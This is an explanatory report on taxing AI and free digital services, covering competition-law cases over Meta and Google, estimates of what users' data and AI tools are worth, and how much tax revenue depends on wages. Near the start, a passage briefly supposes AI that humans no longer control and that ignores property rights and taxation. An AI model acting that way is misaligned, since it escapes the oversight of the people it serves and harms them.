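In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. It doesn't depend on how fast the AI grows. This result relies on a particular assumption about how willing people are to wait for higher consumption. If they are half as willing, the best rate in the example is about 11 per cent. Both rates apply to the whole stock of capital and its growth, so they take much more than the same rates on profit would. At 4 per cent, the tax in the example is 4.80,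 nearly a quarter of the year's growth of 20.

Weinzierl separates two cases that the model combines. If people still control the AI, he thinks taxing its capital would be neither radical nor very harmful. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and losing some investment would matter little in a very rich economy. He adds that such taxes help the public see an economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out.

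If people do not control the AI, he doubts that taxation would mean much, and asks why the AI would let anyone tax it. Korinek and Lockwood partly address this in the later, published version of their paper. They write that the second stage could also arise if a few people who already have all they want owned the AI industry and reinvested its returns. A government could still tax those owners. For AI that nobody controls, the model gives the best tax rate but no way to collect the tax. Growiec and colleagues similarly expect redistribution policies to become irrelevant if AI stops respecting human property rights.

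## How competition law judges markets where users pay nothing

Most of the taxes described so far avoid valuing free services by applying to advertising revenue, group profit, tokens or shares. Competition authorities can't always avoid doing so, because to prove that a company has abused its power over a free service, they have to show how its conduct affected people who paid nothing. Their cases are an early test of whether anyone can measure unpriced value well enough to satisfy a judge.

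### The price test and its substitute

A company's market share depends on how the market is defined. Google has a very large share of web searches but a much smaller share of all the ways people find a plumber. To define a market, authorities imagine that one company controls a group of products and ask whether it would profit from a lasting price rise of 5 or 10 per cent.

Judge James Boasberg uses pencils to explain the test in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Suppose the only pencil maker sells 100 pencils at 1 euro each, and each costs 55 cents to make, for a profit of 45 euros. If it raises the price to 1.05 euros, it earns 50 cents a pencil. If 5 buyers then switch to pens, its profit rises to 47.50 euros, and pencils are a market of their own. If 15 switch, its profit falls to 42.50 euros, so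 pens belong in the same market.

The usual test for defining a market, which looks at whether customers would switch products after a small percentage price rise, does not work when the price is zero. Testing a charge of a few cents instead would not help, because many people would leave rather than enter their card details, and almost any other pastime might then seem to compete with a search engine.

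When users pay nothing, the usual substitute for testing a price rise is to imagine a small, lasting fall in quality. If a social network shows 21 advertisements an hour instead of 20, its revenue per hour rises by 5 per cent, provided advertisers pay the same for each one. It gains as long as users cut their time by less than about 4.8 per cent. Unlike advertisements, weaker privacy and less relevant results have no natural unit, and Copenhagen Economics' *Quality* calls measuring quality a challenging task.

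### How free services came to count as markets

American courts disagreed in 2007 about whether a free service could form a market. KinderStart, a directory and search site for parents of young children, sued Google after the site largely disappeared from Google's results in March 2005 and lost at least 70 per cent of its monthly page views. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in *KinderStart.com, LLC v. Google, Inc* (2007). The judge defined a market as a grouping of sales and noted that KinderStart had not alleged that anyone pays Google to search. He also rejected a market for search advertising as too narrow, because advertisers could buy other space online.

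In *LiveUniverse, Inc. v. MySpace, Inc.* (2007), the federal court for the Central District of California accepted a market for social networking sites. The judge reasoned that if MySpace closed, its members would probably join another network instead of a dating site. This test of what people would switch to doesn't require a price. He still dismissed the case, because MySpace had not unlawfully excluded its rival and the rival had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers.

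Germany amended its competition act in 2017 to provide that a service can belong to a market even if it is free. When assessing a platform's market power, the competition authority must consider factors such as network effects, whether people use several services side by side, and the company's access to data.

The European Commission took the same approach in its 2024 notice on market definition. HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024) explains that the Commission treats the price test mainly as a way of organising evidence and has no duty to apply it. It can use the quality test for free products just as loosely. Crowell & Moring's *Where Markets Meet Their Boundaries* adds that the Commission may define separate markets for a platform's users and its advertisers. It can then consider a product's features, what people use it for, and how hard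 it is for them to take their data elsewhere.

### Google Android and the missing number

The Commission had already used the quality test against Google in 2018, when it fined the company 4.34 billion euros for restrictions on Android phone makers and mobile networks. Google licensed Android without charge, so the Commission asked whether people would leave if the system became slightly worse. It concluded that competition from Apple's iOS was too weak to restrain Google.

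Google objected that the Commission had never specified how much worse quality had to get. In 2022 the EU's General Court ruled that authorities need not set "a precise quantitative standard" of lower quality, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Google Android*. The court also found that users and app developers would not switch, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android*. Houthoff's *General Court in Google Android* (2022) reports that the court annulled part of the decision on other grounds and cut the fine to 4.125 billion euros. Google appealed to the EU's Court of Justice, where Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the judges in June 2025 to dismiss the appeal.

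The Wolters Kluwer commentary concludes that competition law can still apply where exact measurement is impossible. Tax law mostly can't, because a tax office can't bill a company for an amount defined only as "small but significant".

### Germany's case against Facebook

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop adding data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites to people's Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. The authority measured Facebook's power by its share of users, and found that it had more than 95 per cent of daily users of social networks in Germany.

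The Bundeskartellamt argued that Facebook was imposing unfair terms on its users, and used data protection law to decide what fair terms would be. It did not estimate what the users' data was worth. It needed only to show that Facebook had gone further than the rules allowed, whereas a price regulator would need a figure for the competitive price.

The regional court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019. It reasoned in part that data differs from money, because a person who gives data to Facebook can give the same data to anyone else and is no poorer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reinstated the order in June 2020. It stressed that people who wanted a social network without the extra tracking could not choose one. The two courts disagreed about whether users lose anything by handing over data, which is also the central question in Italy's VAT claim.

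The Düsseldorf court then referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2023 (C-252/21). The Court held that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when it judges whether a company has abused its dominant position, but must cooperate with the data protection regulators. Users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company, though its dominance counts against finding that consent valid. Users who refuse processing that the service does not need must not lose the service altogether. The company should offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

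In October 2024 Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the order final, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case. Meta gave users more control over whether it combines their data. The authority imposed no fine, and users received no compensation. Five years of litigation changed what Facebook may collect, but no one had to estimate what the data was worth.

### Pay or consent

In November 2023, Meta relied on the Court of Justice's remark about a fee when it gave EU users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. But the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest platforms, requires that users who won't let a platform combine their personal data across services still get an equivalent version that uses less of that data.

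On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that the choice Meta offered users broke this rule and fined it 200 million euros. The decision covered March to November 2024, after which Meta introduced a free option with less personalised advertising. Meta challenged the decision in the General Court. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new choice from January 2026, between fully personalised advertising and advertising based on less data.

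The DMA ties fines to the seriousness and length of the breach and caps them at a percentage of worldwide turnover, so the 200 million euros is not an estimate of what users lost. A company could pay the same fine for taking valuable data from a few people or nearly worthless data from many.

### Search quality as evidence of monopoly

The United States government's case against Google over search shows that a court may need little evidence about quality. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. He readily treated search as a market even though it is free to use. Google handled about 90 per cent of general searches.

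Google had also run its own version of the quality test, a 2020 study that found it would not lose search revenue if its search results became significantly worse. Mehta likened being able to lower quality without losing users to being able to raise prices. The study did not have to estimate what a good result was worth to any one searcher.

In September 2025 the judge in the Google search monopoly case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement on other companies' devices. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search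 Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports Google's argument that it won by competing on the merits. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law but left its main competitive weapons in place. The first case concerned search and the second advertising technology, where customers do pay. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both. The search remedy treats users' data as valuable, since it requires Google to share some of it with competitors, but the judge could order that without pricing the data.

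### FTC v. Meta and the cost of advertisements

The fullest attempt to measure the quality of a free service came in the Federal Trade Commission's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC, a US competition authority, claimed that Meta, Facebook's owner, had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. It defined that market to include only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

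Because the apps had always been free, the FTC argued that Meta had raised their quality-adjusted price by showing more advertisements. The trial produced several measures of how much users minded:

| Change in advertising | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook showed no advertisements to a small group | They spent 7 per cent more time on it |
| 80 per cent fewer advertisements for teenagers | Meta expected them to use Facebook 3 per cent more often |
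| Half as many advertisements for young adults | Meta expected 1 per cent more Facebook sessions |
| A European version without advertisements at 5.99 or 7.99 euros a month | Fewer than 0.01 per cent of users took it |

Boasberg agreed that users dislike advertisements, though he thought the dislike was slight. He also thought that counting advertisements was not enough, because one for something a person wants bothers them less than an irrelevant one. Users had become steadily more likely to buy something or subscribe after seeing Meta's advertisements, and Meta's practice was to show more only when their quality was improving. He reasoned that if Meta could have profited from showing today's number years ago, it would have done so then.

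The experiments also show why the quality test is hard to apply. If the 7 per cent effect is proportional to the number of advertisements, 5 per cent more of them would reduce the time users spend on Facebook by about 0.35 per cent. That is far less than the 4.8 per cent at which the increase stops being profitable, so Facebook alone would seem to be a market. But the test would give the same result if advertisements hardly bothered anyone, because 5 per cent more of them does not make the app 5 per cent worse.

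The subscription figure has a similar weakness. It shows that very few people would pay 6 euros a month to avoid advertisements, but it does not distinguish those who would pay 3 euros from those who would pay nothing. This gives a tax office another reason not to use the subscription price as the value of everyone else's access.

The FTC also pointed to falling scores in Meta's user surveys. Boasberg found that the scores mostly followed news about the company. They rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they varied between countries where the apps were identical. He gave more weight to how people behaved. When Meta withheld Reels, its short-video feature, from a control group, people who had it spent almost 50 per cent more time on Instagram.

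Boasberg could not believe that users would prefer the apps of ten years earlier. He accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but called direct proof of that elusive. A tax office would face the same difficulty if it tried to value a service by comparing it with what a more competitive market would have produced.

### Creating a price in an experiment

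To define the market, Boasberg asked whether a company that owned Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5 per cent worse. Nobody could observe that, so he relied on evidence of where people went when Meta's apps became costlier or unavailable.

The cleanest evidence came from an experiment by Meta's expert, the economist John List. He recruited 6,000 people and recorded their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a control group a fixed amount and paid the treated group $4 for every hour they cut from their time on Facebook or Instagram, which in effect put a price of $4 an hour on a free service. The treated group cut their time by about two-thirds.

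List then checked how people spent the freed time. If they spread it in proportion to their earlier use, a person who had spent a tenth of their phone time on YouTube would spend a tenth of the freed time there too. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of use. A ratio above 1 suggests that people see the app as a particular replacement for the one they gave up. Among people paid to give up Facebook time, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

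Outages and bans produced similar results. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while a comparison group built from other countries showed no change. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Instagram use was 58 or 72 per cent higher than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure.

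The FTC warned against the Cellophane fallacy. If a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it can, its customers are close to leaving, and products that would not compete at a fair price look like rivals. Boasberg thought this risk was small because advertisements had so little effect on use. His reasoning is persuasive for advertisements but less so for privacy, which the experiments did not vary.

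In FTC v. Meta, Judge Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps. Meta's share was then about 30 per cent of the time people spent on the apps, or 54 per cent without YouTube, by the FTC expert's figures. American courts rarely find a monopoly at either level. Boasberg measured share by time because people often use all the apps, so counting users would make the apps look equally important. More time also lets a platform show more advertisements. He acknowledged that the measure favours video, which takes longer to watch than a photo does to scroll past.

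The FTC appealed in January 2026 to revive its monopoly charge against Meta. It argues that it had to prove a monopoly only as of 2020, when it sued (MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). In August, Meta answered that posts by friends now make up a small fraction of what users see (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

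### Klein v. Meta: five dollars a month

Users who sue for damages have to say how much money each of them lost, which neither the FTC nor the German authority had to do. In *Klein v. Meta*, filed in California in 2020, Facebook users claimed that the company had gained its monopoly by misleading people about its use of their data. Their expert, the economist Nicholas Economides, argued that in a competitive market Facebook would have paid users for that data.

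He called this a negative price and set it at a flat $5 a month, for total damages of $52.8 billion before the tripling that US antitrust law allows, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Witness' Opinions Cannot be the Basis for Finding Antitrust Injury*. The proposed class covered everyone who used Facebook from December 2016 to December 2020. That is $240 a person over 48 months, so the total corresponds to about 220 million people using Facebook throughout.

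In January 2025 Judge James Donato excluded the testimony and refused to let the users sue as a class. He did not doubt that Meta earned a great deal from their data, but in his view Economides had not shown why Facebook would respond to more competition by paying users rather than improving its product. Courthouse News quotes Donato's finding that Economides had cited no "reliable and validated economic literature" for the conclusion that Facebook would pay. Analysis Group, a consultancy that worked for Meta on the case, reports that Donato called the theory "a conclusion of fiat rather than evidence".

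The named users continued the case on their own, seeking about $240 each, according to PYMNTS. Donato ruled against them later in 2025 without a trial. On appeal, Meta argues that ad-funded platforms compete by offering content people want (MediaPost's *Meta Asks Appeals Court To Turn Away Facebook Users In Antitrust Battle*). The users replied in June 2026 that a jury should have weighed the evidence (Law360's *Klein et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026).

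Even if Facebook would have paid something, a flat rate would poorly reflect what each person lost. Someone who posted every day and someone who logged in twice would both receive $5 a month. Bedell (2024) asks how such a case could satisfy US rules on class actions, since each user's harm differs and there are no prices to calculate a common loss from. A tax assessed on each account would meet the same objection.

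### Gormsen v. Meta: a negotiation that never happened

In a British case, the legal academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of more than 46 million people in the UK. She alleges that Facebook abused its power by requiring people to hand over data about what they did elsewhere online in order to use it. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026) puts the claim at about £3 billion, or roughly £65 a person for several years of use.

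In February 2023, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears such claims, refused to let the case proceed. It said the method for establishing users' losses needed "root-and-branch re-evaluation" (Insurance Journal, 2023) and gave her lawyers six months to produce a better one. It approved a revised claim a year later (Tobin, 2024).

Gormsen bases her revised claim on what she calls a fair bargain. According to Meta's *Appellants' Skeleton Argument* (2026), she contends that, without the abuse, Facebook would have paid users for the off-Facebook data. She proposes to calculate the payment with a Nash bargaining model, which predicts how two sides divide the gain from a deal.

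In its simplest form, the payment is c + β(v − c). Here v is the most the platform would pay for permission to use the data, c is the least the user would accept, and β is the user's share of the difference, which is a half if both sides bargain equally well. Suppose permission is worth £12 a year to Facebook and a typical user would accept £2. If they split the £10 difference equally, Facebook pays the user £7 a year.

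The result depends heavily on v. If Facebook negotiates with one person, it loses almost nothing by refusing, since its advertising system works nearly as well without that person's browsing history. If it negotiates with all 46 million together, refusing might take away much of its ability to target advertisements. If v is £3 instead of £12, the payment is £2.50. If v is £1, there is no deal, because the user wants at least £2.

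Meta's defence is that it would never have paid. In response, Gormsen added a claim for user damages, which English courts can award when someone uses another person's property without permission. A builder who drives lorries across a neighbour's field may owe a reasonable fee even if the field is unharmed and the neighbour would never have rented it out. *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), a Competition Appeal Tribunal judgment, sets out how she applies this to data. The court would imagine a negotiation between Facebook, "as a reasonable and willing buyer", and users who were reasonable and willing to sell. The same bargaining model would produce the fee.

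Meta argued that courts cannot award user damages for breaches of competition law. The tribunal let Gormsen add a claim for them in September 2025, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal on 29 July 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Meta Platforms v Lovdahl Gormsen*. In *When "Free" Isn't Free*, Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, sees the judgment as a possible route for other claims over data. But the tribunal will decide only at trial whether to award such damages, according to Macfarlanes' *You can't take something for nothing*. One Essex Court's *Meta's user damages appeal dismissed by the Court of Appeal* (2026) gives the trial date as October 2028.

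| | Klein | Gormsen, ordinary damages | Gormsen, user damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must establish | Competition would have made Facebook pay | Facebook would have paid without the abuse | The law should require a fee for using the data |
| How the model sets the amount | Flat $5 a month | Nash bargaining | Nash bargaining between willing parties |
| Treatment so far | Judge excluded it, and users appealed | Tribunal approved the claim for trial | Courts allowed the claim to go to trial |

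The results differ because Donato asked whether the evidence supported a prediction about Facebook's behaviour, and user damages don't need that prediction. The law assumes a deal, so the parties argue only about its price. The difference does not mean that British judges think data is worth more. No court has yet accepted an amount under either model.

### What a tax office could borrow

A competition authority can win a case by showing that a company has power over users or that its service got worse, but a tax office has to calculate an amount for each taxpayer each year. If experts agreed that permission to use a person's data was worth between £1 and £12 a year, that might be enough to show that taking it without consent harmed the user. A 20 per cent tax on that value would be anywhere from 20 pence to £2.40 a person, or from £9 million to £110 million a year for 46 million users.

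The quality test asks whether enough people would leave a service if it became somewhat worse. The answer is yes or no, so the test doesn't measure how much value there is to tax. Findings of dominance are more useful for deciding which companies to tax. A government could, for example, limit a tax on economic rent to companies with lasting power over their users. But the FTC's case against Meta took five years, and TikTok changed the market in that time, so officials would have to keep reassessing which companies are dominant.

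Boasberg measured market share by time spent, which could improve a profit-sharing formula that counts users. Time spent would separate daily visitors from monthly ones, and platforms already record it. But it would favour countries where people watch a lot of video, so it would work better for dividing profit from similar apps than for comparing a video app with a search engine. It is also a poor substitute for money, since advertisers value an hour of a wealthy person's attention more than an hour of a poorer person's.

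Damages models come closest to producing a tax base, but they usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had obeyed the law. If Facebook would have responded to competition with better features instead of cash, its users have no claim to $5 a month, even though their data is valuable to it. A tax on the exchange would have to be based on the value of the data users actually provided, whether or not Facebook had broken any law.

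The imaginary negotiation used to calculate user damages is an exception, because it sets a price without requiring proof that a sale would have happened. Tax offices already do something similar when they ask what unrelated companies would have paid for a search algorithm, but multinationals and governments have argued over such prices for decades. Gormsen's trial is due to last ten weeks and covers one company's use of one kind of data in one country. A tax office would need a standard rate instead, and companies would contest each input to it.

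Competition rules can also shrink the tax base that Italy wants to use. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give an equivalent service to users who refuse to share data. In the European Commission's view, a difference in service between users who share data and those who refuse might make the data a taxable payment. A platform that complied fully with the Act would remove that difference.

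A free chatbot would give investigators better units for measuring quality than Facebook did. Chatbot makers often set a daily limit on free messages and sell a higher one. If a maker cut its free limit from 60 messages to 57, quality would fall by 5 per cent on that measure, and investigators could see how many people left or subscribed. But the cut would not affect a person who sends ten messages a day, so a tax office still couldn't tell from it what the service was worth to each user.

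## What measurements say free services and data are worth

Economists and statisticians have estimated the value of free services and data by surveying users, dividing a company's revenue by its number of users, looking up the prices of data that companies have sold, or adding up what companies spend on collecting it. For a single service, one estimate can be many times another.

### Paying people to give up a service

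In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published experiments that offered people money to stop using a service for a set period and paid them only if they did. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. The three later helped develop GDP-B, a proposed measure that adds the benefits of free and cheap goods to GDP. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, lists WhatsApp, LinkedIn and digital maps among the services they valued.

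In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in return for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each sum and estimated that half of users would give up AI for $11.48. The average amount users would require was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more. Multiplying that average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

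The average depends heavily on the $500 limit. Twelve per cent of respondents refused that offer, and the calculation leaves out anything they wanted above it. If they had all wanted $1,000, the average would rise by about $60 and the total by nearly half. The answers were also hypothetical, unlike those in the Facebook experiment, because nobody received money or lost access. The economists recruited people through an online survey platform, whose members may be keener on AI than other Americans.

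The median amount users would accept to give up AI for a month has changed much more than the average. The median was 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024 and $3.39 in July 2025, when the average was $98. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). If half of users would have given up AI for about 50 cents a month, nearly all of that value went to the other half.

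Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The surplus had grown since March even though average valuations fell slightly, so the increase came from new users.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, measures what people would pay, using real money. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost could buy access at that cost. Suppose the cost is £2 and a participant values the assistant at £3. She gains £1 if she bids £3 and loses the chance if she bids £1. Bidding £5 gains her nothing more than bidding £3, and she would overpay if the cost turned out to be £4.

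### What companies earn from each user

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 billion people using at least one of its apps each day. That is about $17 per daily user for the quarter, or $5.60 a month. heise online's *Meta cashes in* gives a similar figure for late 2025, $16.56 for the quarter, almost all of it from advertising.

Meta's revenue per person rose by about 24 per cent in a year, as it showed 14 per cent more advertisements and charged 12 per cent more for each. This does not mean that each person's data became 24 per cent more valuable, because advertisers also pay for people's attention, and Meta's accounts don't separate the two. After costs such as engineers and servers, Meta's operating profit was about $1.70 a person per month.

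In Europe, Meta priced its ad-free version at 5.99 or 7.99 euros a month, close to its revenue per person, but almost nobody subscribed.

The price of an ad-free subscription often pays for other benefits too. In an experiment described in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), 306 Americans imagined choosing between versions of ChatGPT. The free version showed advertisements and limited use at busy times, and the $20-a-month plan removed both the advertisements and the limit.

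### What buyers pay for data

Companies sell some data, mostly to AI developers that need text and images to train their models. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 public deals. News was the most common type of data, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the most frequent buyer, with 24. The prices of only 16 deals were public, and they added up to $677.3 million, counting the lowest figure where sources gave a range.

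Very little of this money seems to reach the people who produced the data. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with them, and only one states an amount, $2,500. Reddit, a discussion site, had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its posts. They did get a free site to write on, and Jia and colleagues do not reject that exchange. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, which would come to 60 cents each if it were split equally among 100 million writers.

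Most deals are private, and Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large American and English-language ones. Some buyers were also paying partly to avoid a lawsuit, which raises the price without making the data more useful. Few of the deals cover the kind of data a social network gets from its users. A newspaper's archive is a finished product, whereas a browsing history is useful mainly in combination with millions of others.

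### Pricing one person's data

Jia and colleagues propose a market in which the price of data depends on how much the data improves an AI model. Contributors would pool their data and share the proceeds, perhaps by Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Under this rule, each contributor would receive the average of what they add across every possible order of joining the pool.

Suppose predicting demand on one street is worth 12 euros to a shop, and either Ann's or Ben's purchase records are enough to do it. If Ann shares hers first, she adds 12 euros and Ben adds nothing, and the reverse is true if Ben goes first. Averaged over both orders, each adds 6 euros. With 1,000 neighbours whose records are all equally informative, each gets 1.2 cents. If the shop paid each person only what it would lose without their records, it would pay nobody, because the other 999 sets would do just as well.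 Someone whose habits differed from everyone else's would earn more.

The rule is easy to exploit. If Ann opens a second account with the same records, there are three contributors at 4 euros each, so she collects 8 euros and Ben collects 4. Applying the rule exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 20 contributors can form more than a million combinations and each would need its own test. Jia and colleagues propose training small trial models and extrapolating from them. They have not built the system, and they list two unsolved problems, among others: manipulation, and falling prices for data that many people can supply.

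### Data in national accounts

Statisticians who calculate GDP also have to decide how to treat unpriced value. They revised their international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), in 2025. The target for countries to adopt the new edition is 2029-30, according to *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, an IMF presentation (Sanchez-Munez, 2026).

*Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the United Nations' statistical rules, treats data that a company collects for its own use as an investment and values the data at what the company spends on producing it. Under the draft, a person who agrees to the collection of their data produces nothing and so supplies no service. This conflicts with Italy's VAT argument that users and Meta each supply something to the other, though statistical rules don't bind tax courts.

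The draft gives no separate value to free services from commercial companies, because it values what those companies produce at its price. Households pay for the free services indirectly, when they buy advertised goods or premium versions. Countries may publish a separate account that includes the free services. The price-based method assumes that a company's sales at least cover its operating costs. An AI developer that spends investors' money on free answers doesn't fit that assumption, so GDP may miss part of what it produces.

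Estimates of data investment at cost vary with what statisticians include:

| Country and year | Estimated investment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 0.8 per cent of value added | Data assets, in an older estimate |
| United States, 2022 | About 3 per cent of GDP | Companies' own databases |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 11-12 per cent of value added | Data work plus research, software, mineral exploration and artistic works |

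The older American figure comes from the OECD's *Going Digital to Advance Data Governance for Growth and Well-being*. The newer one comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, where Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, developed a method for applying the new rules. The British figure, from the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026), is higher largely because it covers much more than data. This figure relies on the pay of staff who work with data and the share of their time they spend on it. If AI lets the same staff do the work in half the time, measured investment falls even though the company has as much data as before.

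In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) try to value data by its usefulness to companies. They compare companies' own sales forecasts with forecasts based on the previous year's published revenue, attribute the extra accuracy to private data, and use a model to convert that accuracy into money. They conclude that GDP omits data worth about 1.5 per cent of GDP.

Half of that figure is the benefits that customers receive in exchange for their data. The three economists give the example of a shop that swaps $1 of food for $1 of data. They would count $2, while GDP includes none of it. A company with market power could pay less than the data is worth. If it charges 50 per cent above cost, they assume it gets $1 of data for a discount of 67 cents.

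The economist John Fernald rejects this half because his colleagues assume, rather than measure, that customers get equal value. Fernald (2026) points out in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"* that a food company that pays people $100 in cash to join a focus group gives them nothing that GDP misses. He also thinks the comparison overstates what private data adds, because companies issue their forecasts early in the year, when they can see public information more recent than last year's revenue. In early 2008, for instance, anyone could see a recession coming. He would cut the estimate to about 0.5 per cent of GDP, which covers only better forecasts and leaves out most of what data is worth to a company like Google.

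### One service, several values

The table compares monthly per-person figures for Facebook or its owner, Meta. The figures come from different years and countries, and Meta's revenue and profit cover all its apps.

| Figure | Amount | Whose value it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the median user wanted for giving up Facebook, in the 2019 study | $48 | The user's |
| Price of a European version without advertisements | 5.99 or 7.99 euros | What Meta asks to replace its advertising |
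| Meta's revenue, spring 2026 | $5.60 | Meta's receipts |
| Taxable cost implied by the Milan prosecutors' estimate for 2021 | About 2.40 euros | Meta's spending on the service |
| Meta's operating profit, spring 2026 | $1.70 | The shareholders', before tax |
| One person's data, if Meta keeps everyone else's | Close to nothing | What Meta would lose if one person refused |

These amounts can all be correct at once. Facebook is worth $48 a month to someone whose friends and family use it, but Meta provides it free and earns what advertisers will pay to reach her. Advertisers would still pay most of that if she kept her browsing history private, because Meta can guess her tastes from people who read the same pages. Each person's data therefore adds close to nothing on its own, and summing those values across 3.6 billion people would greatly understate what their data earns together.

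The figures for AI chatbots also differ widely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue at about $14.2 billion for 2025. Even if the 115 million American users had paid all of it, they would have paid only about $10 a month each. That is close to the median monthly value of $11.48 but a twelfth of the average.

### Which figures could support a tax

Revenue is the easiest figure to audit, since companies already report it and digital services taxes apply to it. A tax office can also check costs, but it would have to attribute them to users, as Italy must for its VAT claim. The price of a data sale appears on an invoice, so ordinary taxes can apply to it. Sale prices are a poor guide to the value of data that a company never sells, especially when the prices of most known deals are undisclosed.

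A company can manipulate the price of an advertisement-free version because it sets that price itself and could withdraw the version. The economist Laura Veldkamp, quoted by Columbia Business School, suggests that regulators could require companies to offer one price to customers who share their data and another to those who don't. The gap would be a visible price for data. A company could shrink the gap to cut its tax, but it would then lose data because more customers would refuse to share. Shapley payments lack this check because duplicate accounts cost little to create, and officials would also need to test the company's models.

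Consumer surplus is the least suitable tax base, because people can't spend the benefit they would be taxed on. A 20 per cent tax on the surplus from AI would raise $34 billion a year if nobody changed their behaviour, compared with less than $3 billion from the same tax on the $14.2 billion of revenue. Split equally among users, the tax on surplus would be $24.90 a month, and more than half of them would stop using AI rather than pay it. A charge of 20 per cent of the median surplus would be $2.30 a month. Surveys would also become less reliable if people knew that their answers determined their tax.

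Surplus estimates are more useful for predicting what users would lose if a tax led a company to start charging. Based on the March 2026 answers, charging $12 a month for AI tools that are now free would drive away at least half of their users, because people will usually pay less to get something than they demand to give it up.

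## How much tax revenue depends on paid work, and what AI agents change

When a free chatbot does something people used to pay for, its users gain, but the government may lose revenue, because a large part of that revenue comes from taxes on wages. The loss depends on how many jobs AI replaces and where the saved money goes. AI agents complicate this further because they can buy, sell and swap things without a person on either side of the transaction.

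### How much revenue comes from wages

In the average OECD country in 2023, personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent of tax revenue and social security contributions 25.5 per cent, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Together they supplied 49 per cent. Their combined share is 63.5 per cent in the United States, including state and local taxes, and only Germany's is higher, at 64.8 per cent. In Chile and Colombia it is below 15 per cent.

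These totals overstate the dependence on wages, because people also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and business income. The OECD (2025) divided personal income tax by source for 29 countries and found that tax on employees' pay averaged 6.0 per cent of GDP, out of 8.6 per cent for all personal income tax. If that 70 per cent share holds across the OECD, wages supply about 42 per cent of all tax revenue, including social contributions.

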